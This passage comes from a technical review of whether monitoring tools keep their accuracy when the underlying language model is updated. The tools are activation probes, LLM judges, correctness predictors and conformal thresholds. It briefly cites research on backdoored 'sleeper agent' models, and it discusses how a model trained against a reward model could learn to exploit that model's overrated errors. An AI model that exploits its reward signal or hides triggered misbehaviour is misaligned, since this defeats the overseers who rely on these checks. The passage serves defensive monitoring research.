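The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but using a probe to flag prompts requires one. By default, logistic regression flags a prompt when its estimated probability of harm is above 50%. At this threshold, the four probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts on the base models. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that OR-Bench includes because they sound harmful.

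On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless but alarming prompts. The AUC on these prompts changed by at most 0.042, and it rose for Llama-3.1-8B. Most likely, harmful and harmless prompts both got higher scores after distillation.

A small shift of this kind can cause many more false alarms. If a threshold flags 5% of harmless prompts and every score then rises by half a standard deviation, it will flag about 13% of them, while the AUC stays the same. A new threshold would correct this without retraining the probe.

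The false alarms on the base models are a separate problem. They suggest that the probes partly detect how alarming a prompt sounds. Changing the threshold would reduce these false alarms only by letting more harmful prompts through. Some of them may also be due to errors in the labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

### Where in the prompt the probe reads

Tsatsos's probes read the last few tokens of the request. Many other probes read the position from which the model produces its answer, and Laubrock found that updates affect this position much more.

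Laubrock studied six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had gone through instruction tuning and any later stages. The task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes to make the same judgement from either the average activation over the text's tokens or the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

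When probes read activations at the tokens of the text, moving them between a base model and its post-trained version reduced d′ by at most 0.15 on average, at any depth in the network. Many of these probes had near-perfect scores, which can hide a loss. But even on short chat messages, which were the hardest texts to classify, the largest loss for any model was 0.16.

At the last token, the loss in d′ grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network, depending on the kind of text. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 3, a loss of 0.7 would lower the AUC from 0.98 to 0.95, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.78.

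These losses occurred even though the test was easier than Tsatsos's. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations with that model's own averages and standard deviations, which removes any shift common to all texts. A hospital could do the same with unlabelled outputs from a new f. This might also correct some thresholds, though neither study measured that.

Laubrock also fine-tuned one base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some training sets also included about 2,000 examples of the authorship question. On newspaper texts, the loss of d′ at the last token in the upper layers was 0.22 without these examples, 0.86 when they had random labels and 2.09 when they had correct labels. At the tokens of the text, d′ fell by almost nothing with any of the training sets. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models worked about as well as those on the base model, so the information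 was still there but in a different direction.

Training a model on the property that a probe detects may therefore be especially damaging to a probe that reads the answer position, such as Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations at a yes-or-no answer. This is a concern for alignment predictors because vendors fine-tune their models to be correct and to refuse harmful requests, properties that many probes detect. However, Laubrock tested the effect on only one model and one kind of judgement.

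An update can also change how well a probe transfers to new data. Laubrock trained truth probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested them on negated ones. On the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus (an open Swiss model), the probes had d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. The probes apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". New probes trained in the same way on the fine-tuned versions had AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.98 on the negated statements. A team that has tested its probe on new kinds of prompts may therefore have to repeat the test after an update.

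### Checkpoints from a single training run

A model also changes during its initial training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testing each checkpoint on benchmarks is slow because the model has to write out its answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. This reduced the time per checkpoint from about 47 minutes to 3.

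The questions came from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The team had each checkpoint answer every question eight times and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers. To compute the AUC, the team counted a question as solved if at least half of the answers were correct. The probe had nearly 30,000 training questions, which gave it far more labels than a typical alignment predictor has.

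Results depended heavily on the type of probe. The best one was a small transformer that reads the activations at every layer. Another, the LoRA probe, adds small trainable corrections to the language model's weights.

| Probe and model | Training step of the probe's checkpoint | AUC on that checkpoint | AUC on the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
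| Small transformer, Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| LoRA, OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Liu and colleagues say the LoRA probe declines because it learns corrections that suit the old weights, which further training changes. A linear probe had an AUC of only 0.58 even on the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had little accuracy to transfer. The stable result therefore applies to one relatively complex probe trained on many labels.

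The team concludes that the relation between activations and correctness hardly changes during training. Another possible explanation is that the probe partly recognises hard questions. A question that is hard for an early checkpoint is usually hard for a later one, so a predictor of difficulty would transfer well even if it contained no information about the particular model. A text-only baseline, like the ones Wang and colleagues and Tsatsos used, would help to separate the two explanations.

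Liu and colleagues also tested probes at later stages of OLMo 3's training. When they moved a probe from an early to a late checkpoint of the instruction-tuning stage, its AUC stayed at 0.74. For the reasoning version of the model, the AUC stayed at 0.79. They trained and tested each probe within a single stage, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on the base model would work on the finished chat model.

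Another of their experiments shows that damaging a model can affect a probe's ranking and its probabilities differently. The team added random noise to the weights of OLMo 3 7B's 800,000-step checkpoint, then applied the probe trained on the undamaged version.

| Version of the model | Actual share of correct answers | Predicted share | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Moderate noise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
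| Strong noise | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

With strong noise, the probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, but it predicted that 46% of the answers were correct when only 29% were. A hospital that relied on the predicted share would have greatly underestimated the damage, although the fall in that share from 52% to 46% might still have been a warning.

### Models without a common base

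A probe is much less likely to transfer directly between models that do not share a base. Tsatsos cites an experiment by a team at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. A direction that detected the misbehaviour worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals, but only if they came from the same base model.

Model stitching translates between the two sets of coordinates. (Laubrock uses the same term for joining layers without any translation.) Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran two models on the same ordinary text and recorded both models' activations for every token. They then fitted a map of the form

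x_old ≈ P·x_new + q,

where P is a matrix and q is a vector. Fitting it requires no labels, because the target for each new activation is just the old model's activation for the same token. P doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different numbers of coordinates. The team fitted a second map in the opposite direction at the same time and penalised the pair if a round trip did not lead back to the starting point.

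With this map, the old probe's score becomes

w·(P·x_new + q) + b = (Pᵀw)·x_new + (w·q + b).

This is again a linear probe, with new weights Pᵀw and a new constant, so it can run on the new model directly.

The team tested this on eight classification tasks with two small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m (70 and 160 million parameters). A probe trained on the smaller model's activations and transferred to the larger model with the map, without retraining, was about as accurate on average as a probe trained on the larger model.

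Probes on sparse features did less well. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team trained probes on 1 to 50 of these features. When they transferred both the features and the probe, accuracy on most tasks was higher than with random features but lower than with a probe made for the larger model. Retraining the probe on the transferred features closed most of the gap, but it requires running labelled examples through the new model.

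Chen and colleagues stitched together only models from the same family, which were trained on the same data and used the same tokens. They leave tests across families to future work, so it's not clear whether the method would help a hospital that switches to another vendor. Even within a family, the translation loses information. When they started a computation in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and finished it in the 9-billion-parameter version, the error in predicting the next word (the cross-entropy loss) was 39% higher than for the larger model alone.

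Results can also be good on average but poor for individual properties. The team used the map between the two Gemma models to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output. These vectors were meant to change the language of the response, and after transfer they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. A transferred probe could likewise work for some properties and not others, so it needs testing on labelled outputs before anyone relies on it.

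Stitching also requires running both models on the same text and reading their activations. If the vendor withdraws the old model first, the map can be fitted only if someone has saved the old activations together with the text.

### The claim that a one-degree change destroys a probe

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They report that a change of about 1° in the activations lowers a safety classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, and they argue that developers must retrain such classifiers after every update. If this were right, the classifiers in Tsatsos's study should have failed completely.

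The team took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained logistic regression on the activations of two Qwen models. They first rescaled each activation vector to length 1. To imitate an update, they added random noise to the test comments' vectors and rescaled them again. They did not test the classifiers on any updated model.

The figure of 1° does not match the formula in their appendix, which adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The smaller model has 896 coordinates, so for σ = 0.02 the length of the noise vector is about

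√896 × 0.02 ≈ 0.6.

In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.033, so noise with σ = 0.02 in each coordinate is about 60% of its size. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the angle between the original and noisy vectors is about arctan(0.6), or 31°. The angle would be about 1° if the whole noise vector, rather than each coordinate, had a length of 0.02. At σ = 0.01, where the team reports that the AUC fell by less than 5%, the angle is about 17°.

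In Tsatsos's preliminary run, distillation moved individual activations by 16° to 38°, and this hardly affected the AUC. An angle of 31° is within that range, but the comparison is rough because the models, layers and scaling differ.

The difference probably arises because Sahoo and colleagues drew new noise for every comment, while an actual update changes the network once for all prompts. With new noise each time, two similar comments could move in opposite directions. This adds a different random amount to each score and mixes up the ranking. After an update, similar prompts tend to move in similar ways, so much of their order can survive. In the simplest case, the update adds the same vector v to every activation, so every score changes by w·v and the AUC stays the same.

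Liu and colleagues also used random noise, but their experiment is closer to an actual update in this respect because they added the noise to the weights once and ran all questions through the same damaged model. The AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

A second test gives another reason to doubt the reported collapse. Sahoo and colleagues also tried a "directional" change, which adds one fixed vector to every comment's activations. By the argument above, this should barely affect the ranking, since the rescaling afterwards changes the vectors' lengths by only a few per cent. Yet they report that the AUC again fell to about 0.5. The paper's formula doesn't explain this drop, so the code may have done something different.

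Their theoretical explanation doesn't predict a collapse either. They estimate that at σ = 0.02 the squared score of a typical comment is 2.79 times the variance of the noise. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 0.6 times the typical score, so the noise would reverse the classification of a typical comment about 5% of the time. Comments near the boundary would be reversed more often, but overall accuracy would still be far better than chance.

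The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to detect. It compares a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, so the difference could be due to size. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found the opposite for harmful requests. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned models had higher AUCs on XSTest than probes trained on the base models.

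Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently from their noise. Their confidence measurements are useful even if the noise is unrealistic. When their classifier failed, its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8, so a team that monitors only confidence could easily miss such a failure.

### Untested models and thresholds

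The positive results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos's base models date from 2024, and DeepSeek made all four distilled successors. No comparable public test covers the much larger models companies now sell, and outsiders generally can't run one because they can't access the activations.

Nearly all the successful transfers were also between models with a common base, but a common base doesn't guarantee success. Tsatsos cites work on sparse autoencoders that transferred almost perfectly from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version but poorly between two versions of Google's first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most tests of changes that keep the same base model, such as a different sampling temperature or lower numerical precision, concern calibrated thresholds instead of probes and are discussed below with the measurements of coverage.

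The studies mainly report AUC or d′, and none measured the false discovery rate after an update. The false alarms in Tsatsos's study and the overestimated pass rates in Liu and colleagues' both occurred while the AUC was nearly stable. A hospital that selects reports automatically can therefore treat a stable AUC as a reason to keep the old probe, but it still needs labelled outputs from the new model to set the threshold. It may also have to ask the vendor whether the new model shares a base with the old one, since a version number alone doesn't show this.

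## Experiments that test judges and correctness models on newer models' answers

Judges and correctness models read text, so they can run on any new f, but they may be less accurate on its answers than on the old model's. The evidence is mixed. One correctness model did as well on answers from unfamiliar models as on answers from familiar ones, but judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers.

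### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted nine language models into a weak group and a strong group to imitate the arrival of better models. The weak group includes Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, and the strong group includes their successors, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong models 42% to 50%.

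The judges see a question with one right and one wrong answer and have to pick the right one. Both answers come from the same model, so judges can't rely on differences in style between models. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the team presented each pair in both orders and counted a success only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

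The team made judges from three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. For each, it built one training set from weak models' answers and one from strong models' answers, using three answering models per set. Each set had about 70,000 examples. This was affordable because the problems have known solutions, so nobody had to grade the answers by hand. GPT-4o wrote several assessments of each pair, some with the right verdict and some with the wrong one, and the team used them in three training recipes:

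- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate assessments with the right verdict.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make these assessments more likely relative to those with the wrong verdict.
- The combined recipe does both at once.

Mistral-24B with the combined recipe illustrates the study's main measures. After training on weak models' answers, it succeeded on 71.4% of weak pairs and 65.2% of strong pairs. After training on strong models' answers, it succeeded on 68.5% of weak pairs and 71.1% of strong pairs.

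- Future-proofing is the weak-trained judge's score on strong pairs minus its score on weak pairs: 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points.
- The gain from retraining is the strong-trained judge's score on strong pairs minus the weak-trained judge's score on the same pairs: 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9 points.
- Backward compatibility is the strong-trained judge's score on weak pairs minus the weak-trained judge's score on them: 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 points.

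These are the results on mathematics questions that were not in the training data, in percentage points:

| Judge | Recipe | Future-proofing | Gain from retraining | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| | Combined | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| | Combined | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
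| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| | Combined | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Retraining always helped, though some SFT judges barely improved. (The paper attributes the largest gain, 7.6 points, to Mistral-24B with DPO, but in its raw scores that gain belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.) Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so a score has a standard error of about one point and the smaller differences may be noise.

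The effects were weaker on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields and on which the team tested Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Future-proofing ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points, and the gain from retraining was 1.3 to 4.4 points. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore seems to depend on the subject.

### Continued training and unseen questions

Retraining a judge from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continuing the training of weak-trained judges on strong models' answers. They write that this nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three judges. Their raw scores on strong pairs don't support this:

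| Judge, trained with DPO | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continued training closed about half of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral-8B. This training may have been too short, since it made one pass through the strong answers, compared with three when the team trained the judges from scratch.

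New questions lowered the scores more than new models did. On average, weak-trained judges scored 4.6 points lower on new questions than on new answers to their training questions, and 3.6 points lower on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. The strong-trained Mistral-24B with the combined recipe dropped the most, from 81.3% to 71.1%. Before training, Mistral-24B scored almost the same on both sets of questions, so the new ones weren't harder. The judge had probably memorised something about its training questions, perhaps the solutions.

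If a hospital tested a judge before an update by having the model f write new reports on the judge's training scans, the judge would look better than it is. In actual use, the hospital's new patients all count as unseen questions.

### Newer answers and harder answers

The judges may have scored lower on strong models' answers because those answers are harder to judge, rather than because the judges were out of date. Before any training, the three judges already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong pairs, with an average drop of 3.5 points. After training on weak answers, the drop was 3.6 points. The team used the same questions for both groups, so harder questions can't explain the drop. A more likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. For example, it may get nearly every step of a proof right but miss a special case.

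But difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Judges trained on strong answers scored higher on strong pairs than on weak ones in eight of nine cases, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The gain from retraining, which averaged 4.1 points, is better evidence than future-proofing because it compares two judges on the same pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs cancels out. On weak pairs, judges trained on strong models' answers did about one point worse on average than judges trained on weak models' answers, so strong models' answers aren't better training material in general. Judges therefore benefit from training on the kind of answer they will assess.

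It's unclear whether the recency or the strength of the answering models affects the judges' performance, because the stronger models in the study are mostly also the newer ones. The overlap isn't perfect, since Ministral-8B, which is in the weak group, came out in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5. A better test would include new models that are no stronger than the old ones. A vendor might release such a model to cut costs, and the study doesn't show how well an old judge would do on its answers.

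### One correctness model for many models

Xiao and colleagues got more encouraging results with correctness models. To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own correctness, they first fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy. When they also saw Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting which were right. The team attributes this to Qwen2.5-72B knowing more of the correct answers.

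A model seems to have little privileged knowledge of whether its answers are correct, at least in this form. This is useful for anyone who replaces f, because a separate g can predict whether f's answers are correct almost as well as f can.

The team then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and tested this general predictor on MMLU answers from two other models. The table compares it with specific predictors (Qwen3-8B models trained only on the tested model's graded answers) and with the tested model's own estimate (the probability it gives to "yes" when asked if its answer is correct).

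| Answers from | Predictor | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | General | 80.0% | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| | Specific | 78.7% | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| | Own estimate | 68.2% | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 87.1% | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| | Specific | 87.3% | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| | Own estimate | 87.0% | 0.861 | 0.074 |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when most answers are right. Gemma3-27B, one of the eight training models, answers 78.8% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicts "right" would also be 78.8% accurate. The specific predictor for Gemma3-27B reached only 79.6%, though its AUC of 0.81 shows that it separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

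The general predictor was not trained on any answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, yet it did about as well as predictors trained on roughly 10,000 of their answers. Qwen3-32B is much larger than the predictor. The comparison somewhat favours the general predictor because it had eight times as much training data as each model-specific predictor. Its performance may therefore come partly from the number of labels rather than the variety of models.

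Another test helps explain why the predictor transfers. The team removed the answering model's name from the input of a version that otherwise received only the question and the chosen option. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but the AUC hardly changed (0.852 to 0.847), and both remained above those of specific predictors with the same input. The predictor apparently relies mostly on its own knowledge of the subject, which still applies when f changes.

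People who can't fine-tune a model can instead put five graded answers to similar questions into its prompt. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUC on Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.73 to 0.80 and lowered its ECE from 0.17 to 0.12, but it did not improve the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### A new dataset and 5% of its labels

Xiao and colleagues also took a general predictor trained on MMLU and applied it to TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

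| Predictor on TriviaQA | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, recalibrated with 5% of TriviaQA's labels | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Specific, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.895 | 0.023 |

The team concludes that correctness prediction transfers better between models than between datasets. This is true of the predicted probabilities, but the ranking of answers transferred just as well to the new dataset, where the general predictor's AUC equalled that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself.

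The recalibration fits a smooth curve that turns each stated probability into the frequency of right answers observed at that probability. It barely changes the order of the answers, so the AUC stays the same. Accuracy rises because it depends on which answers score above 0.5, and the curve moves some of them across that line. Judging by the sizes of the paper's datasets, 5% is about 700 answers. (How few labels would be enough is discussed below under recalibration.)

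For a hospital in a similar position, this would mean keeping the old g and using new labels to adjust its probabilities. However, both datasets contain only factual questions that an 8-billion-parameter model can often answer itself. A predictor that relies on its own knowledge will have less of it to use on unfamiliar subjects, which may well include X-rays.

### Choosing answers and training on the scores

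So far the predictor has only assessed answers. Developers also use reward models to train f, but a reward model that assesses answers well can be much less useful for training.

If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt the scores r₁ and r₂, its estimate of the probability that the first is better is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Adding 5 to both scores does not change it, so a given score can mean different things on different prompts.

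Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for reward models. On most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so chance accuracy is 25%. They then checked whether benchmark scores predict success in two practical uses.

In best-of-N sampling, f writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward, while f's weights stay the same. The team used 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measured the quality of the chosen answers on seven tasks. Across 113 reward models, this quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's benchmark score.

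In reinforcement learning, f writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes f's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times, with a penalty that limits how far f moves from its starting point. The team used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, then measured the trained models' average scores on nine tasks. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training.

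| Reward models | Number | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

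The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The Llama-based reward models were the best on the benchmark and at picking from 16 answers, but training with them raised f's average by at most 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine matching reward models. Even with the matching reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark, f averaged 60.2 after training.

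Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning had a milder version of this problem. They also did well on the benchmark, but eight of the nine matching reward models were better at picking answers.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. A shared base was enough for many probes to keep ranking prompts correctly after an update, but it was not enough here.

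Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a predictor than best-of-n sampling because it makes overrated answers more common. Suppose g badly overrates a kind of wrong answer that f writes once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-16 sampling can pick such an answer for at most about 1.6% of prompts, because only those prompts have one among their 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning could make f write such answers most of the time.

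Malik and colleagues do not establish that this caused the weak results. Average scores after training with the Llama-based reward models were slightly above the starting point, which looks more like a weak training signal than like f exploiting errors. But the team reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the table would not show a later decline. They cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model's usefulness for training also depends on how much its scores vary between f's answers. If the Llama-based reward models gave Tulu's answers similar scores, f would have had little to learn from.

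The paper also reports that, on 977 prompts, reward models ranked the answers of the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did. If a predictor only assesses answers and a vendor switches to an f that is related to g, this bias could raise the scores even if the answers are no better.

### A calibrated judge and a changing model

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked a judge's probabilities while f was learning from them. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra layer trained to choose between options. When asked whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, it returns a probability p, averaged over both orders of the options. A two-parameter formula then calibrates it:

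r = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. If a is positive, the formula keeps the answers in the same order. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 graded answers from four other models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku) and then kept them fixed.

They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step, using r as the reward. The model's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the known solutions and 72.8% when the rewards were random.

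The comparison judge used the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration procedure, but did not have the extra layer. It took its probabilities from those the language model gave to the option letters.

| Measured on the answers written during training | Judge with extra layer | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average probability minus actual share of right answers | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.13 to −0.09 |

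Both judges ranked the new model's answers very well, but their probabilities were too low, especially the comparison judge's. The error hardly changed over the 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the new model had learned to get high scores for wrong answers. Each judge's scores were used to train a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B, so the two columns refer to different answers. The study also had only one run per reward, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

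A fresh copy of the judge trained only on 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B usually got wrong gave less reliable probabilities. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. ECE rose to 0.11, and AUC fell to 0.89. The judge gave a probability above 0.5 to 65% of the right answers, and it judged 9% to 10% of the wrong ones correct. If the same threshold applies to both figures, the judge accepted about 110 right answers and 80 wrong ones per 1,000, so about 42% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

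Much of the error in the judge's probabilities could come from a change in the share of right answers. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were right, or odds of 0.56 to 1. On the hard problems the odds were 0.20 to 1, about 0.36 times as high. If right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, the odds at every score must fall by that same factor. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.27, and a score of 0.8 to about 0.59. On the full set of problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved about two thirds of them at least half the time, so right answers were probably more common than in the calibration data. That would explain why the judge's probabilities were too low there.

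Changing b would correct this kind of error, and Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred graded answers to hard problems. But changing b would not restore the lost AUC, so the remaining errors were probably also harder to recognise.

They also applied the calibration from mathematics to four other kinds of task without refitting it. On all four, ECE fell for their judge but rose for the comparison judge. Their judge was still overconfident on programming, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. A judge that can't run the code may miss errors that a test would find, and recalibration can't reveal those errors.

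### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between Singh and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues comes from what they measured. When AUC is computed over many questions, a predictor can raise it by recognising hard ones. If f answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, a predictor that scores only the difficulty of the question would have an AUC of about 0.74. It would do no better than chance on a pair with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. As with Liu and colleagues' checkpoint probes, the ability to recognise hard questions should transfer easily to a new f. Singh and colleagues' pairs exclude this ability and test only whether a predictor can tell right answers from wrong ones.

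The two studies also differ in the number of source models. Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models with a wide range of abilities, so a new model was likely to be about as strong as one of them. Singh and colleagues trained each judge on three models from one group and tested it on a group with about twice the success rate. The comparison suggests that varied source models help, but neither study varied their number while keeping the number of labels fixed.

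How hard the errors are to spot probably matters more than either study alone can show. Strong models' answers were harder to judge even for untrained judges, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had a lower AUC on hard problems even though the answers it judged still came from a version of Qwen3-1.7B. An update that removes f's obvious mistakes could therefore lower g's AUC even if g is not out of date.

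The RewardBench 2 result differs from the other results because the model was optimised against the predictor. A hospital that only uses g to select reports does not optimise f against g. But the vendor may have trained the new f with a reward model, and if that reward model overrates the same mistakes as g, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that g overrates. High-scoring errors would then become more common, which violates the condition for stale calibration to be harmless. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no exploitation of the judge, but they trained for only 100 steps, and their judge and f both came from the Qwen family.

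None of the four studies chose a threshold that met an error target on an old model's answers and then counted the errors among the new model's answers it accepted. An AUC of 0.88 on an unfamiliar model is good reason to keep using the predictor's ranking, but the results on hard mathematics problems show that a judge with an AUC of 0.89 can still accept a large share of wrong answers.

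## Measured coverage when the calibration data are out of date

Most of the experiments on probes and judges measured ranking. Four recent studies instead set a threshold in one situation and check how often its guarantee holds in another. They mostly measure the coverage of prediction sets, so their results apply only indirectly to a hospital that selects reports by FDR.

For a multiple-choice question, a common method scores each option as 1 minus the probability that the model f gives it. Suppose a team has 99 questions with known answers and wants 90% coverage. It scores the right answer to each question and uses the 90th lowest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.75, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99, the set includes its right answer at least 90% of the time, by the same ranking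 argument as for conformal p-values.

Coverage is an average over all questions, while the FDR concerns only the outputs that someone trusts. Coverage depends on the scores of correct answers, and the FDR depends mainly on how often mistakes get high scores. Both guarantees rely on comparing new scores with old ones, so either can fail if the way f produces its scores changes.

### The same model with different settings

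*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the trained model and the questions fixed and changed only how the model ran. It varied the numerical precision by storing the model's weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Vendors use fewer bits to save memory. It also set the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top option, to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Combining these settings gave 12 configurations.

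The experiments covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks. CommonsenseQA has everyday reasoning questions, DBpedia-14 has texts to sort into categories, MMLU-Pro has harder exam questions with up to ten options, and MobileActions covers phone functions. Each calibration set had at least 2,500 labelled examples, so chance explains little of the results below.

The table shows coverage when each model runs at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. The target is 0.90. "Matched" means that the calibration data came from this configuration. The other columns give the average and lowest coverage across the 11 other configurations used for calibration.

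| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, the sets missed the right answer about 36% of the time on average instead of 10%, though nobody had retrained the model or changed the questions.

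The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right answer is B and the threshold, set at a temperature of 1, is 0.75, so the set keeps options with a probability of at least 0.25.

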